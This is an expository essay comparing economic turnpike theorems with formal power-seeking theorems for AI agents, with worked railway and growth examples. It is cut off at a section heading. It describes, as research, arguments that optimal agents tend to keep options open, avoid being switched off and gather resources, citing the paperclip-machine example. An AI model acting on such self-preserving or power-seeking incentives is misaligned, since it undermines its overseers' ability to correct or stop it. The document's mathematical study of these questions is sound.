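# Turnpike theorems and power-seeking theorems: how far the mathematics runs parallel

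## What do the two kinds of theorem claim, and who has compared them?

Turnpike theorems are results in capital theory, the branch of economics that studies how a stock of productive goods grows when its owners reinvest what it yields. They show that planners who want different things at the end of a long plan should follow nearly the same path for most of it. Power-seeking theorems, which come from research on AI safety, show that for most goals an agent could have, the best course of action keeps more options open. Economists proved the main turnpike theorems in the 1950s and 1960s, and computer scientists have been proving power-seeking theorems since 2015, with almost no contact between the two literatures. Yet both kinds of theorem let us predict something about what an optimiser will do from the structure of its surroundings, before we specify exactly what it wants.

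### Decision processes

The power-seeking theorems are set in a *Markov decision process*, or MDP, which is a set of states and actions in which the current state and action fix the probabilities of the next state. For example, if a woman on holiday travels by train, the state is the town where she wakes up, and her actions are to stay or to board one of that morning's trains. Her action determines where she wakes up next if the trains always run, but only the probabilities if a strike might strand her. "Markov" means that where she can go next depends on the town she is in, not on how she got there.

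A *policy* is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, such as "from home, go to the junction; from the junction, take the coast line; on the coast, stay". A *reward function* represents the traveller's goal by giving each state a number, such as 9 for a day on the coast and 4 for a day in the mountains. A different reward function describes a different traveller on the same railway.

Two more quantities determine how she adds up rewards. The *horizon*, T, is the number of days over which she judges her plan. The *discount factor*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight she puts on a reward one day later relative to the same reward now. With γ = 0.9, a day on the coast worth 9 today counts for 8.1 if it comes tomorrow and about 7.3 if it comes the day after. In work on MDPs, the plan often runs for ever instead of ending at a horizon, and discounting keeps the total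 finite. An agent with γ close to 1 is called *farsighted*.

The timing of rewards also matters. The power-seeking theorems use *running* rewards, which the traveller receives if she enjoys each day for itself. The oldest turnpike theorems use only a *terminal* reward, as if she cared only where she was on the last morning because her ship sailed from one particular port.

### Capital, technology and balanced growth

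In the simplest turnpike model, the state is the economy's *capital stock*, a list of how much of each good exists, such as seed or oxen. The *technology* is the set of available production processes, each of which turns one bundle of goods at the start of a period into another at the end. The planner's action is to choose how much of each process to run with the available stock. A growth plan is therefore a deterministic decision process, in which each action has only one possible outcome.

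Turnpike theory descends from a model that John von Neumann described in 1937. The model has constant returns to scale, so doubling the inputs doubles the outputs, and land and ore are not scarce. It counts what workers eat as another input instead of representing labour and consumption separately, and all other output goes back into production.

Growth is *balanced* when every good grows by the same factor. An economy that goes from 100 sacks and 20 oxen to 110 and 22, and then to 121 and 24.2, is growing in balance at 10 per cent a period. Some mixes of goods allow faster balanced growth than others. Von Neumann proved that a fastest rate exists, and that there are prices at which, with interest charged at that rate, the processes in use break even and no other process makes a profit. The mix of goods that grows at this fastest rate is the *turnpike*. Economists also call it the von Neumann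 ray, because with constant returns only the proportions matter, and all mixes with the same proportions lie on a straight line from zero.

### What each theorem claims

Suppose a planner has a starting stock, T periods, and a *target*, meaning the proportions of goods that the final stock should have. The planner wants only to make the final stock as large as possible in those proportions. *Paths of Economic Growth that are Optimal* (Radner 1973, a reprint of a 1961 article) proves the classic turnpike theorem for this problem. For any chosen distance from the turnpike, there is a limit on how many periods a best path can spend farther away than that, and the limit does not depend on T.

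This number stays the same however long the plan is. If it is 12, a plan of 15 periods may be close to the turnpike for only three of them, but a plan of 1,200 periods must spend at least 99 per cent of its time close to it. Planners who want different final goods, such as oxen or seed, may have different numbers, but over a long enough plan their economies look alike nearly throughout. Radner singled out two conditions as the most restrictive. The first is that the planner's valuation of final stocks must be homogeneous, which means roughly that scaling two stocks by the same factor never changes how they compare. The second is that, at von Neumann's prices, the turnpike must be the only direction of growth that earns the maximum profit, so that every other mix makes a loss.

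For the other theorem one needs a measure of how many options a state leaves open, and how good they are. Turner (2019), in *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*, proposed one under the name POWER. Draw a reward for every state independently from one distribution over the numbers between 0 and 1. Find the best total, discounted by γ, that an agent could collect from state s under those rewards. Then average over all the draws:

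POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × (average best value from s − average reward of a single state)

The subtraction removes the reward of the agent's current state, which the agent cannot control. The factor in front keeps POWER from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. A state with only one possible future has the minimum POWER, which equals the average reward. POWER is highest at a state from which the agent can reach any state in one step and then stay in it.

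In the railway example, suppose one train from home goes to a village with no onward connection, and another goes to a junction where the traveller must change for one of three towns. She can stay in the village or in any of the towns for good. If each place's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the village has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw, and the junction has a POWER of 3/4, the average of the best of three. A very patient traveller cares almost only about where she settles. Each of the four places to settle is equally likely to be her favourite, so the junction is the better first stop for about three-quarters of reward functions. A very impatient traveller compares one day in the village with one day at the junction, so the junction is the better first stop for only about half.

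Changing the discount factor γ can also change which of two states has more POWER. Turner compares a state that offers two permanent options immediately with one that offers three after one period. If rewards are uniformly distributed, the state with three delayed options has more POWER only when γ exceeds 2/3.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved the general theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Suppose the futures available after one action include a copy of those available after another, plus others. Then, under conditions on the discount factor and on what counts as a copy, the action with the larger set of futures is optimal for most reward functions. The proof counts reward functions by swapping rewards among states, so "most" is not an estimate of which goals people will actually give to machines.

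The word "most" refers to periods in the turnpike theorem and to goals in the power-seeking theorem. Under Radner's conditions, the optimal path stays near the turnpike in most periods, whatever the target. In the power-seeking theorem, moving towards states that keep more options open is optimal for most goals, but for some it is not, however long the horizon.

### Where the theorems come from

Von Neumann's article appeared in English in 1945. *Samuelson Turnpike and Optimal Growth Theory, 1940s–1960s* (Chu, 2021) recounts that it inspired Paul Samuelson to write a first turnpike paper, a 1949 research memorandum for the RAND Corporation. The memorandum stated the theorem as a conjecture and remained unpublished until 1966. The name comes from *Linear Programming and Economic Analysis* (1958), in which Robert Dorfman, Samuelson and Robert Solow likened the fastest balanced growth to "a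 turnpike paralleled by a network of minor roads". A turnpike is an American toll highway. The minor roads may be best for a short trip, but for a long one it is better to drive to the turnpike, even if that adds some mileage at either end.

Their theorem was local and covered two sectors, and its proof was not quite complete. In 1963 Lionel McKenzie rigorously extended it to any number of sectors. Radner had already proved a global theorem, which holds from any starting stock that contains some of every good. His proof introduced the method that later writers adopted, which assigns a loss of value to each period spent away from the turnpike.

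The subject then widened. In the 1960s, according to Chu, Samuelson reworked Frank Ramsey's 1928 model of saving, in which the planner adds up the utility of consumption along the way. Tjalling Koopmans and McKenzie then rewrote articles of their own to take account of it. "Turnpike theory" has since covered at least two things, which Khan and Piazza (2018) separate in *Turnpike Theory, a Current Perspective*: Samuelson's 1949 conception, which has a finite horizon, and McKenzie's broader 1976 outline, which includes the convergence of plans that never end. Samuelson's conception is the more natural one to compare with power-seeking, because the planner's goal there consists only of the target. In a Ramsey model the planner also has a running reward, and changing that reward can move the turnpike.

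The power-seeking theorems began as an informal argument. In 2008 Stephen Omohundro argued that most highly capable AI systems would have incentives to preserve themselves, keep their current goals and gather resources, whatever their purpose. The stock example is a machine that makes paperclips, which has an incentive to avoid being switched off because it can predict that fewer paperclips will exist if it is. In 2012 Nick Bostrom refined this argument into the *instrumental convergence thesis*, which holds that certain means are useful for so many different final goals that a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

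Steven Pinker objected that "thinking does not imply subjugating", and other critics thought that crediting machines with a drive for power mistook them for people. In a 2019 draft, Turner tried to settle the matter by proof. The draft dealt only with deterministic finite MDPs, and its results on power-seeking held only in the limit as γ approaches 1. The 2021 paper, which Turner wrote with Logan Smith, Rohin Shah, Andrew Critch and Prasad Tadepalli, derives the tendency to seek power from symmetries in the environment.

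There are other formal treatments, and the dispute is now about their value. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, lists four, from a model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares in 2015 to a paper by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár in 2023, and examines how far they bear on the chance of an existential catastrophe. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the theorem of Turner and colleagues cannot be the basis for claiming that AI systems would pursue their goals to catastrophic effect. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is more favourable. It restates the thesis in abstract decision theory and finds "at least an element of truth" in it. It cautions, however, that without knowing something of an agent's final goals, one cannot always say which of two options gives the agent more power. The thesis is more useful for prediction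 when an agent has a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power.

### What has been said about the link

Very little has been written comparing the two kinds of theorem. In a 2020 revision of his draft, Turner remarked that turnpike theory in economics studies "a similar notion", and cited McKenzie. The final version drops the claim of similarity and keeps only the sentence "turnpike theory studies how certain paths of accumulation tend to be optimal". Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), repeats that sentence in a short list of precedents for the study of convergence, next to the biological observation that flight evolved independently more than once.

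The citation is a fair pointer, but it blurs how the theorems differ. The phrase "tend to be optimal" comes from power-seeking theorems, which count goals. Radner's theorem involves no distribution over targets and no majority among them. *Turnpike Theory* (McKenzie 1976) also works mainly with the later kind of growth model and proves theorems that do not even require an optimal balanced path to exist. A reader who followed the citation would therefore not first find the result about planners with different targets.

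Turner's draft also contains an illustration surprisingly similar to the one from 1958. To reach a randomly chosen point on Earth as fast as possible, you would probably start by driving to the nearest airport. This is a good first move for most destinations, but a bad one for somewhere down the street. In the 1958 illustration, the middle of every sufficiently long journey is on the turnpike. We need to examine the proofs to tell whether the two illustrations describe the same fact about optimal behaviour or different facts that happen to suit the same metaphor.

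No fuller formal comparison appears to be in print. Operations researchers have proved turnpike theorems for MDPs, but those concern what happens to an agent with one fixed reward function as its horizon grows. The theorems on both sides have published proofs, but the joint example, the step-by-step matching of the two arguments and the proposals for moving techniques across below are new derivations without published proofs.

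## How does a turnpike theorem show that different targets share one path?

The 1958 passage that compared balanced growth to a turnpike, reprinted in Trélat and Zuazua's *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond* (2025), also describes the best mix of capital to hold in the middle of a long plan. This is the mix that grows fastest, and "even if it is not the desired one, it is temporarily optimal". If that mix includes seed, a planner who wants only oxen at the end should hold seed for most of the plan.

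Radner's proof makes this remark precise. It values every stock at one fixed set of prices and shows that no plan can make that value grow faster than a certain rate. A plan then loses at least a fixed percentage of the value in each period it spends away from the turnpike. If it spends too many periods away, it ends up worse than a simple alternative available to every planner. The version below follows McKenzie's later restatement for a finite list of production processes.

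### The von Neumann model

The model has n goods and m activities. Entry a(i, j) of the input matrix A is the amount of good i that activity j uses up when it runs at unit level, and entry b(i, j) of the output matrix B is the amount of good i that it yields one period later. The planner chooses a level for each activity. If x is the list of these levels, total input is Ax and total output is Bx. If p is a list of prices, the value of a stock z is p·z, and pA and pB list the cost and revenue of each activity at unit level.

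An equilibrium consists of activity levels x, prices p and a growth factor α, none of them negative, such that

Bx ≥ αAx

pB ≤ αpA

pBx > 0

Under the first condition, output is large enough to run every activity at α times its old level in the next period. Under the second, no activity earns more than its cost plus interest, where the interest factor is also α. The third requires the economy to produce something of value.

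The first condition multiplied by the prices and the second multiplied by the activity levels together give pBx = αpAx, so total profit is zero. Since no activity makes a profit, every activity in use must exactly break even. By the same reasoning, any good whose supply exceeds what growth at α requires must have a price of zero. Von Neumann (1945), in *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium*, made both consequences part of the definition.

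He found α by solving two problems. The first is to choose activity levels that let the economy grow as fast as possible. At any given levels, the good with the smallest ratio of output to input limits growth, so the aim is to make that smallest ratio as large as possible. The second is to choose prices that make the interest factor as low as possible while leaving no activity with a profit. At any given prices, the lowest such factor is the largest ratio of revenue to cost among the activities, so the aim is to make that largest ratio as small as possible. Von Neumann proved that the two problems give the same value. The proof needed a generalisation of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, and he noted that the problem was closely related to one he had solved in game theory.

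Von Neumann's model has a unique growth factor, although several activity mixes or price lists may go with it. He ensured this by assuming that every activity uses or makes at least a little of every good, which prevents the economy from splitting into parts with different growth rates. Later versions use weaker assumptions. According to QuantEcon's online lecture *Von Neumann Growth Model (and a Generalization)*, an equilibrium exists if every activity needs some input and every good is made by some activity. The lecture credits John Kemeny, Oskar Morgenstern and Gerald Thompson with adding the third equilibrium condition in 1956, which excludes equilibria that produce nothing of value. A further property, *irreducibility*, means that no smaller group of goods can be produced without goods from outside the group, so the economy cannot split into independent parts.

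The turnpike is the ray of stocks proportional to Ax. The prices p convert a list of goods into a single number, and nobody in Radner's planning problem needs to trade at them. The whole proof consists of following that number through time.

### Why time away from the turnpike costs value

A growth path is a sequence of stocks y₀, y₁, …, y_T. In each period the planner puts the current stock to work, so y_(t−1) = Ax_t for some activity levels x_t, and the next stock y_t is at most Bx_t, because she may throw some output away. The no-profit condition then gives

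p·y_t ≤ pBx_t ≤ αpAx_t = αp·y_(t−1)

The value of the stock can therefore grow by a factor of at most α in any period. This bound holds for every feasible path, whatever the planner's target.

Now suppose that every mix of activities other than the equilibrium mix makes a strict loss, so that p(B − αA)x′ < 0 for any x′ that is not a multiple of x. This is the second of the two conditions that Radner singled out as most restrictive. It is not enough on its own, because a path could spend a thousand periods away from the turnpike with losses so small that their total stayed negligible.

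The *value-loss lemma* closes this gap. For every distance ε > 0 there is a factor δ, with 0 < δ < 1, such that

pBx′ ≤ δαpAx′

whenever the proportions of x′ differ from those of x by at least ε. In a period spent that far away, value grows by a factor of at most δα instead of α.

The lemma follows from a compactness argument. Because only proportions matter, we can scale every mix so that its activity levels add up to one. The mixes at least ε away from the equilibrium mix then form a closed and bounded set. For each of them, take revenue divided by α times cost. Every mix in the set makes a strict loss, so its cost is positive and this ratio is below 1. Because the cost is never zero, the ratio varies continuously over the set. A continuous function on a closed and bounded set reaches its maximum, so the maximum ratio is also below 1. We can take this maximum as δ, or any small positive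 number if the maximum is zero.

Panek (2022), in *Gale Economy with Investments and Limit Technology*, proves a version of the lemma in the same way. His model describes technology with a set of feasible input-output pairs instead of two matrices, and he measures how far the stock, rather than the activity mix, is from the turnpike.

As the tolerance ε shrinks, δ approaches 1 and the penalty approaches zero, so the theorem can show that a path is close to the turnpike but not that it is exactly on it. If the technology is smooth and curved around the turnpike, the penalty shrinks roughly with the square of the distance from it, so halving the tolerance roughly quadruples the number of exceptional periods the theorem allows.

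### The comparison path and the count

To turn the penalty into a limit, the proof needs a lower bound on how well an optimal path does. Suppose that the initial stock y₀ contains some of every good. The planner can then discard whatever does not fit the turnpike's proportions, keep a smaller stock y on the ray, and run the equilibrium activities for the rest of the plan. Her stocks along this *comparison path* are y, αy, α²y and finally α^T y. She is unlikely to choose it, because it wastes goods at the start and ends with the turnpike's mix instead of the mix she wants. But it is feasible, so her best path must do at least as well.

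Write ȳ for her target, a bundle containing the goods in the proportions she wants. She judges a final stock z by

ρ(z) = the minimum of z(i)/ȳ(i) over the goods i in the target

This is the number of complete target bundles in z. If the target is one ox per sack of seed, 100 sacks and 20 oxen contain 20 bundles, and the other 80 sacks are not counted.

Let τ be the number of periods in which her optimal path is at least ε away from the turnpike. The proof then consists of one chain:

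α^T ρ(y) ≤ ρ(y_T) ≤ p·y_T / p·ȳ ≤ δ^τ α^T p·y₀ / p·ȳ

The far left is the number of bundles at the end of the comparison path, since a stock α^T times as large as y contains α^T times as many bundles. The optimal path must end with at least as many. Its final stock contains ρ(y_T) bundles worth p·ȳ each, so ρ(y_T) is at most the stock's total value divided by p·ȳ. That value grew by a factor of at most α in each of the T periods, and by at most δα in τ of them.

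The factor α^T appears at both ends and cancels. What remains is δ^τ ≥ ρ(y) p·ȳ / p·y₀, or, in logarithms,

τ ≤ ln[p·y₀ / (ρ(y) p·ȳ)] / ln(1/δ)

The comparison path falls short of the speed limit by a fixed proportion that does not depend on the horizon T. It loses part of this at the start and the rest at the end. An optimal path cannot lose a larger proportion, and each exceptional period adds to its loss.

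Suppose the turnpike has five sacks of seed per ox and grows by 10 per cent a period, and an ox is worth five sacks at equilibrium prices. The planner starts with 150 sacks and 20 oxen, together worth 250 sacks. She could reach the turnpike at once by discarding 50 sacks, leaving a stock y worth 200. If she wants equal numbers of sacks and oxen, y contains 20 bundles worth six sacks each, or 120 in all. If δ is 0.95, value grows by at most 4.5 per cent in a period outside the tolerance, and τ is at most ln(250/120)/ln(1/0.95), or about 14.3. The optimal plan therefore spends at most 14 periods outside the tolerance, whether it lasts 50 periods or 5,000.

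The ratio 250/120 is the product of 250/200 and 200/120. The first factor is the loss from throwing goods away to get onto the turnpike, and the second is the loss from throwing goods away to leave it. They correspond to the extra mileage at either end in the 1958 metaphor. A real planner would leave the turnpike more efficiently, by shifting production towards oxen in the last few periods, and the bound allows this.

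### One bound for every target

So far, the limit of 14 periods applies to only one target. If the limits for different targets could be arbitrarily large, then for any given horizon some planners might never come near the turnpike. The bound allows a stronger conclusion, because the target affects the bound only through ρ(y) p·ȳ, the value of the target bundles contained in y.

Suppose that every price and every component of y is positive. As the planner takes target bundles out of y, some good k runs out first. The bundles then contain all of good k that was in y, and this alone is worth p(k)y(k). Hence, for every target,

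ρ(y) p·ȳ ≥ p(k)y(k) ≥ μ

where μ is the smallest of the products p(i)y(i). If we replace the target's term in the bound by μ, we get

τ ≤ ln[p·y₀ / μ] / ln(1/δ)

This limit no longer depends on the target. The worst case is a planner who wants only the good whose holding in y is worth least. In the illustration, the 100 sacks in y are worth 100 in total, and so are the 20 oxen, so μ is 100 and the limit is 17 periods for any target.

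Two planners who start from the same stock but want different things therefore have at most 34 exceptional periods between them. In every other period, both are within ε of the turnpike, and so within 2ε of each other. In a plan of 1,000 periods, there are at least 966 in which an observer who ignores differences of up to 2ε cannot tell from the mix of activities which planner wants oxen and which wants seed.

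In some versions of the model, positive prices follow from other assumptions. Panek (2020), in *Almost “very strong” multilane turnpike effect in a non-stationary Gale economy*, derives them from strict loss and free disposal. If oxen had a price of zero, a planner on the turnpike could add oxen she didn't need to her inputs. Her proportions would then differ from the turnpike's without any loss of value, which strict loss rules out. The matrix version above applies strict loss to activities but not to idle goods, so a price could still be zero there.

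The argument then fails for a target made up only of free goods, because the target's value p·ȳ is zero and the value of the final stock puts no ceiling on the number of bundles in it. Suppose straw is a by-product that nobody needs on the turnpike, and a planner wants only straw. Losses at equilibrium prices do not directly measure how much straw she gives up. The theorem as proved does not cover her, although a modified argument may. Strict loss implies that every activity uses at least one input with a positive price, so the straw produced in the last period is at most some multiple of the value of that period's inputs. If the turnpike yields any straw, this restores a bound with different constants. The modified argument fails if straw can be stored or can multiply without using anything of value, because strict loss then fails too.

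### How much work homogeneity does

Radner's other restrictive condition is that the planner's valuation of final stocks must be homogeneous. The function ρ has this property because doubling a stock doubles the number of bundles in it. In the chain, homogeneity lets us factor α^T out of ρ(α^T y) and cancel it. Panek keeps the condition but allows many other valuations. His utility function must be continuous, increasing, concave and homogeneous, and must never exceed a fixed multiple of the stock's value at equilibrium prices. This bound replaces the step from bundles to their cost.

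Radner's theorem covers only homogeneous preferences. A planner might instead want oxen until she had a hundred and mostly seed after that. Her target would then, in effect, change with the size of the economy, and so with the length of the plan. But a bound that holds for every target should also hold for a changing one, and there is a direct argument that it does when prices and y are positive.

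Suppose a path spends so many periods away from the turnpike that δ^τ p·y₀ is less than μ. Its entire final stock is then worth less than α^T μ. Its final holding of each good i is therefore also worth less than α^T μ, and so less than α^T p(i)y(i), the value of good i at the end of the comparison path. So the comparison path ends with strictly more of every good. No planner who prefers more of everything would choose the first path, and the argument does not require her preferences to be homogeneous.

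The value-loss argument works only for planners to whom waste eventually matters, so it still excludes a planner whose wants have a limit. If she needs a hundred oxen and has no use for more, a long enough horizon gives her many ways to succeed. She can let the herd stand idle for decades, or grow it in the wrong proportions, and still have her hundred at the end.

### What the other assumptions do

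Constant returns to scale allow the comparison path to keep growing by α however large the economy becomes. They also mean that only the proportions of an activity mix matter, so the lemma needs to cover only a bounded set. Because the technology does not change, the same p, α and δ apply in every period. Theorems for economies with changing technology need additional conditions on how it changes.

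If the initial stock contains every good, the planner can reach the turnpike immediately. Otherwise she may need time to get there, or may be unable to get there at all, for instance if she has no oxen and only oxen produce oxen. Panek assumes instead that some feasible path reaches the turnpike before the plan ends, and remarks that the turnpike would otherwise be a highway without connections to local roads. If the approach takes s periods, his bound on the number of exceptional periods contains an extra factor α^s inside the logarithm. A slow approach therefore raises the bound, but by an amount that again does not depend on T. In his 1976 article on time-dependent models, McKenzie defined "reachable" stocks and used the definition to derive turnpike theorems by the value-loss method.

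With a finite list of activities, strict loss can hold only if the turnpike uses a single activity that produces all the goods jointly. The profit of an activity mix is the sum of the profits of its activities, and in equilibrium each activity in use breaks even. If the turnpike used two activities, say a seed farm and a cattle ranch, the planner could run them in a different proportion, or run only one, and still break even. Strict loss therefore fails in an economy where separate industries make separate goods. The condition is more natural in Radner's own setting, which allows infinitely many processes, so that a planner can vary the proportions of a joint technology continuously.

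Control theorists have since found that the turnpike property requires something close to strict loss. Their version, *strict dissipativity*, roughly means that every period away from the best steady state incurs at least a certain loss, after adjusting for changes in a stored quantity that corresponds to the value of the stock. *Dissipativity and optimal control* (2021) derives the turnpike property from strict dissipativity by the same kind of count. If an optimal path spent too much time outside the neighbourhood, it would violate an inequality that every optimal path must satisfy. The converse also holds for discrete-time systems that a controller can steer to the steady state from anywhere, and freely near it, provided that the turnpike property covers nearly optimal paths as well.

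### All but a fixed number of periods, or all but a fraction

When strict loss fails because several activities break even, the set of break-even mixes is called the *von Neumann facet*. The value-loss argument still limits the time that a path spends far from the facet, but it doesn't restrict movement along the facet, because switching between mixes there causes no value loss. To prove that a path approaches the turnpike itself, one also has to show that paths which stay on the facet settle down there instead of cycling.

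McKenzie did this in 1963 for an economy with separate industries, but he obtained a weaker guarantee. Like Dorfman, Samuelson and Solow in the original theorem, he showed that for any tolerance and any fraction, every sufficiently long optimal path stays within the tolerance for all but that fraction of the time. Radner's theorem implies this, because a fixed number of periods becomes a negligible share of a long plan. The reverse does not follow, because the number of periods outside the tolerance can grow without limit while their share of the plan shrinks. If the number grew like the square root of the plan's length, a plan of 10,000 periods would have 100 of them, or 1 per cent, and a plan of a million would have 1,000, or 0.1 per cent.

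A fixed bound on the time spent away from the turnpike is now standard in the theory. *Turnpike Properties in Optimal Control* (Faulwasser and Grüne, 2020) states the general property as a bound on the time a path spends outside a ball around the steady state. The bound may depend on the ball's radius, but not on the horizon or on where the path begins.

Neither form of the theorem determines when the exceptional periods occur. In the chain, δ^τ depends on the number of losses, not on their timing. Panek calls a theorem of this kind "weak". A "strong" turnpike theorem confines the exceptions to the beginning and end of the plan, and a "very strong" one puts the path exactly on the turnpike for almost all periods. The highway metaphor describes the strong version, since a driver doesn't leave the turnpike halfway and then come back. Radner's count allows a few such detours, but it still guarantees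 at least one long uninterrupted stretch. In a 1,000-period plan, 17 exceptional periods can divide the other 983 into at most 18 stretches, so at least one must last 55 periods or more.

The difference matters once there are many planners. With two, the weak theorem already ensures that they are together nearly all the time. With a hundred planners and up to 17 exceptions each, somebody could be away from the turnpike in every one of 1,000 periods. The weak theorem also doesn't establish that planners with different targets begin in the same way, which would take a separate theorem, because all the exceptions might come first. Khan and Piazza (2009), in *Classical Turnpike Theory and the Economics of Forestry*, recount that McKenzie distinguished three kinds of turnpike. In an "early" turnpike, plans with the same initial stock and different final stocks stay close together in their first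 periods. A "late" turnpike concerns the distant future of plans without a fixed end. The "middle" turnpike is Samuelson's original conception, which Radner proved in its global form.

For some problems there are proofs of the strong version, with an explicit formula. Trélat and Zuazua prove one for a system that moves in continuous time, whose motion is linear and whose running cost is quadratic. A planner must take the system from a state x₀ to a target x₁ in time T, and pays along the way according to the squared distance from some desired state and control. If x̄ is the best state at which to remain, then at every time t the distance from x̄ is at most

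C (|x₀ − x̄| + |x₁ − x̄|) (e^(−νt) + e^(−ν(T−t)))

provided that the controller can steer the system wherever she likes and that T is not too small. The positive constants C and ν do not depend on T, x₀ or x₁. In the middle of a long plan both exponentials are tiny, so any large departure from x̄ has to come near one of the ends.

All planners in this problem share the same running cost, which determines x̄. They differ only in their target x₁, which can change the size of the final departure from x̄ but not the rate at which its effect fades going back from the end of the plan. However, the formula gives no single limit, valid for all targets, on the time spent outside a given tolerance, because the limit grows with the logarithm of the target's distance from x̄, and in an unbounded space that distance can be arbitrarily large. The von Neumann model avoids this difficulty because a target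 there is only a set of proportions, and none is farther from the turnpike than a stock consisting of a single good.

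## How does a power-seeking theorem show that most goals favour the larger set of options?

Radner's proof puts a price on every good and follows the value of one planner's stock through time. A power-seeking proof instead starts from a goal that makes the smaller set of options the better choice, and swaps the rewards of a few states to get a goal that makes the larger set better. Different starting goals give different swapped goals, so the goals that favour the smaller set cannot be in the majority. Most of the technical work is finding out when such a swap exists, while critics mostly question whether counting goals in this way reveals anything about the goals of real machines.

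### Visit distributions and POWER

The railway is the same as in the introduction, except that one train from home now goes to a halt, where the only onward train runs to the village. Another still goes to the junction, which has trains to three towns: one on the coast, one in the mountains and one by a lake. The traveller can settle for good in the village or any of the towns, but she must leave the halt or the junction the next morning.

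A policy determines how often she will be in each place. Turner and colleagues record this in a *visit distribution*, a list with one entry for each state. The entry is the expected number of visits to that state, where a visit t days from now counts as γ^t of a visit. If she changes at the junction and settles on the coast, the entries are

home: 1

junction: γ

coast: γ² + γ³ + γ⁴ + … = γ²/(1 − γ)

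and zero everywhere else. To find the policy's total discounted reward, multiply each entry by the reward of that state and add up the results. If f stands for the visit distribution and R for the list of rewards, the total is f·R.

The railway determines F(s), the set of all visit distributions that the traveller can produce from state s. Her goal enters only through R, and to act optimally she picks the f in F(s) with the largest f·R. Some members of F(s) are never the strictly best choice. For example, if a shuttle ran between the coast and the mountains, alternating between them for ever would never be strictly better for her than settling in the town she liked more. A visit distribution is *non-dominated* if it is the strictly best choice for at least one reward function.

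In this notation, the best value in the formula for POWER is the largest f·R over all f in F(s). A forced wait lowers POWER towards its minimum. For example, suppose the traveller had to spend a day at another stop before reaching the junction. With γ = 0.9 and uniform rewards, that stop would have POWER 0.1 × 1/2 + 0.9 × 3/4 = 0.725, compared with 0.75 at the junction.

The 2020 draft drew every state's reward independently from a single distribution. The final version allows any bounded distribution over reward functions, so the ranking of states can depend on the distribution. If the distribution nearly always gives the village a high reward and the towns low ones, the halt has more POWER than the junction. A general claim that the junction has more POWER therefore requires a rule for counting the distributions under which it does.

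### Orbits, and what "most" means

The *orbit* of a reward function is the set of all reward functions made by rearranging its values among the states. With seven places and seven different rewards, the orbit contains 7! = 5,040 reward functions. They describe travellers whose likes and dislikes are equally strong but attach to different places.

Turner and colleagues compare two actions within each orbit by counting the versions of the reward function that make each action strictly better. Versions that make them equally good count for neither. The junction train is better for *most* reward functions if its count is at least as high as the halt train's in every orbit. A tie is enough, so "most" can mean exactly half. The requirement covers every orbit, however unevenly its rewards are spread, so it assumes nothing about how strongly agents prefer one outcome to another.

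The same definition covers distributions over reward functions. Permuting a distribution can change which states tend to have high reward, so we count the permuted distributions under which one state has more POWER than another, or one action is more likely to be optimal than another. If every state's reward is drawn independently and in the same way, permuting the distribution changes nothing. Its orbit then has only one member, so a result that holds for most of the orbit holds for that distribution.

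### The swap

The proof requires the larger set of futures to contain a *copy* of the smaller one. The futures after action a contain a copy of those after action a′ if some *involution* φ, a permutation that swaps some pairs of states and leaves the rest alone, turns every visit distribution that begins with a′ into one that begins with a. On the railway, swapping the halt with the junction and the village with the coast turns the trip through the halt to the village into the trip through the junction to the coast, with the same timing.

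Write V(a, R) for the best total reward that the agent can get after taking action a. Suppose that R favours the smaller set, so V(a′, R) > V(a, R). Let φR be the version of R in which the exchanged states have also exchanged their rewards. Then

V(a, φR) ≥ V(a′, R) > V(a, R) ≥ V(a′, φR)

For example, suppose γ is 0.9 and the rewards are 2 for the halt, 9 for the village, 3 for the junction, 4 for the coast, 6 for the mountains and 1 for the lake. Without the reward for the first day at home, which both trips share, the village trip is worth 74.7. The best trip through the junction goes to the mountains and is worth 51.3, so this traveller takes the halt train.

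After the swap, the junction has a reward of 2 and the coast a reward of 9. The coast trip is now worth 74.7, as the village trip was before, and another trip through the junction might be worth more, which explains the inequality on the left. The village trip is now worth 35.1, as the coast trip was before. This cannot be more than 51.3, because the coast was already one of the options through the junction, which explains the inequality on the right. So the traveller who preferred the halt has a counterpart who prefers the junction.

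No two versions share a counterpart, because repeating the swap leads back to the original. Each version that favours the halt therefore has its own counterpart in the same orbit that favours the junction, so at least as many versions favour the junction as favour the halt. In many orbits, more versions favour the junction than the halt, because some favour it both before and after the swap, for instance when the lake has by far the highest reward.

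### The propositions and their conditions

Proposition 6.6 of Turner and colleagues applies the swap to POWER. If F(s) contains a copy of the non-dominated part of F(s′), then s has at least as much POWER as s′ for most bounded reward distributions, at every discount factor from 0 to 1. The junction and the halt meet this condition.

Proposition 6.9 compares actions. Suppose that at state s the futures after a contain a copy of those after a′. Then, again at every discount factor:

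- If the agent cannot return to s after taking a′, action a leads to at least as much POWER on average as a′, for most bounded reward distributions.
- If the agent can reach the states that lie beyond a or a′ only by taking one of these two actions at s, or an action with identical effects, then a is at least as likely to be optimal as a′, for most reward distributions.

The condition for optimality ensures that the swap does not affect the value of other actions. Suppose an express train also ran from home straight to the coast. When the swap moves the reward of 9 from the village to the coast, the express benefits too, and it may now beat both other trains. The goal that favoured the halt then has no counterpart that favours the junction, and the counting argument fails. The condition also fails if the traveller can return home from the junction and take a third train, because every place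 that train leads to can then also be reached through the junction. The condition therefore excludes many moves that an agent can undo.

The halt is on the railway because a copy must match in timing as well as in number. On the original railway, the traveller reached the village directly, so her visit distribution had two non-zero entries. The distribution for any trip through the junction to a town has three, so no permutation turns one into the other. Without the halt, most goals can favour the village.

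Suppose γ is 1/2 and the rewards −1, −2, −4, −8, −16 and −32 are assigned to the six places of the original railway. The village is better whenever its reward is higher than the average of the junction's reward and the best town's. Each reward on the list is twice as bad as the one before, so this average is always lower than the next reward above the lower of the two. The junction is therefore better exactly when the village has a lower reward than both the junction and the best town. The village's reward is lower than the junction's in half of all arrangements, but in a twentieth of all arrangements it is lower than the junction's and still higher than all three towns'. The junction is therefore better in 9/20 of the arrangements, or 324, and the village is better in the other 396, because a low enough reward at the junction can outweigh the choice of three towns.

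### When only the long run counts

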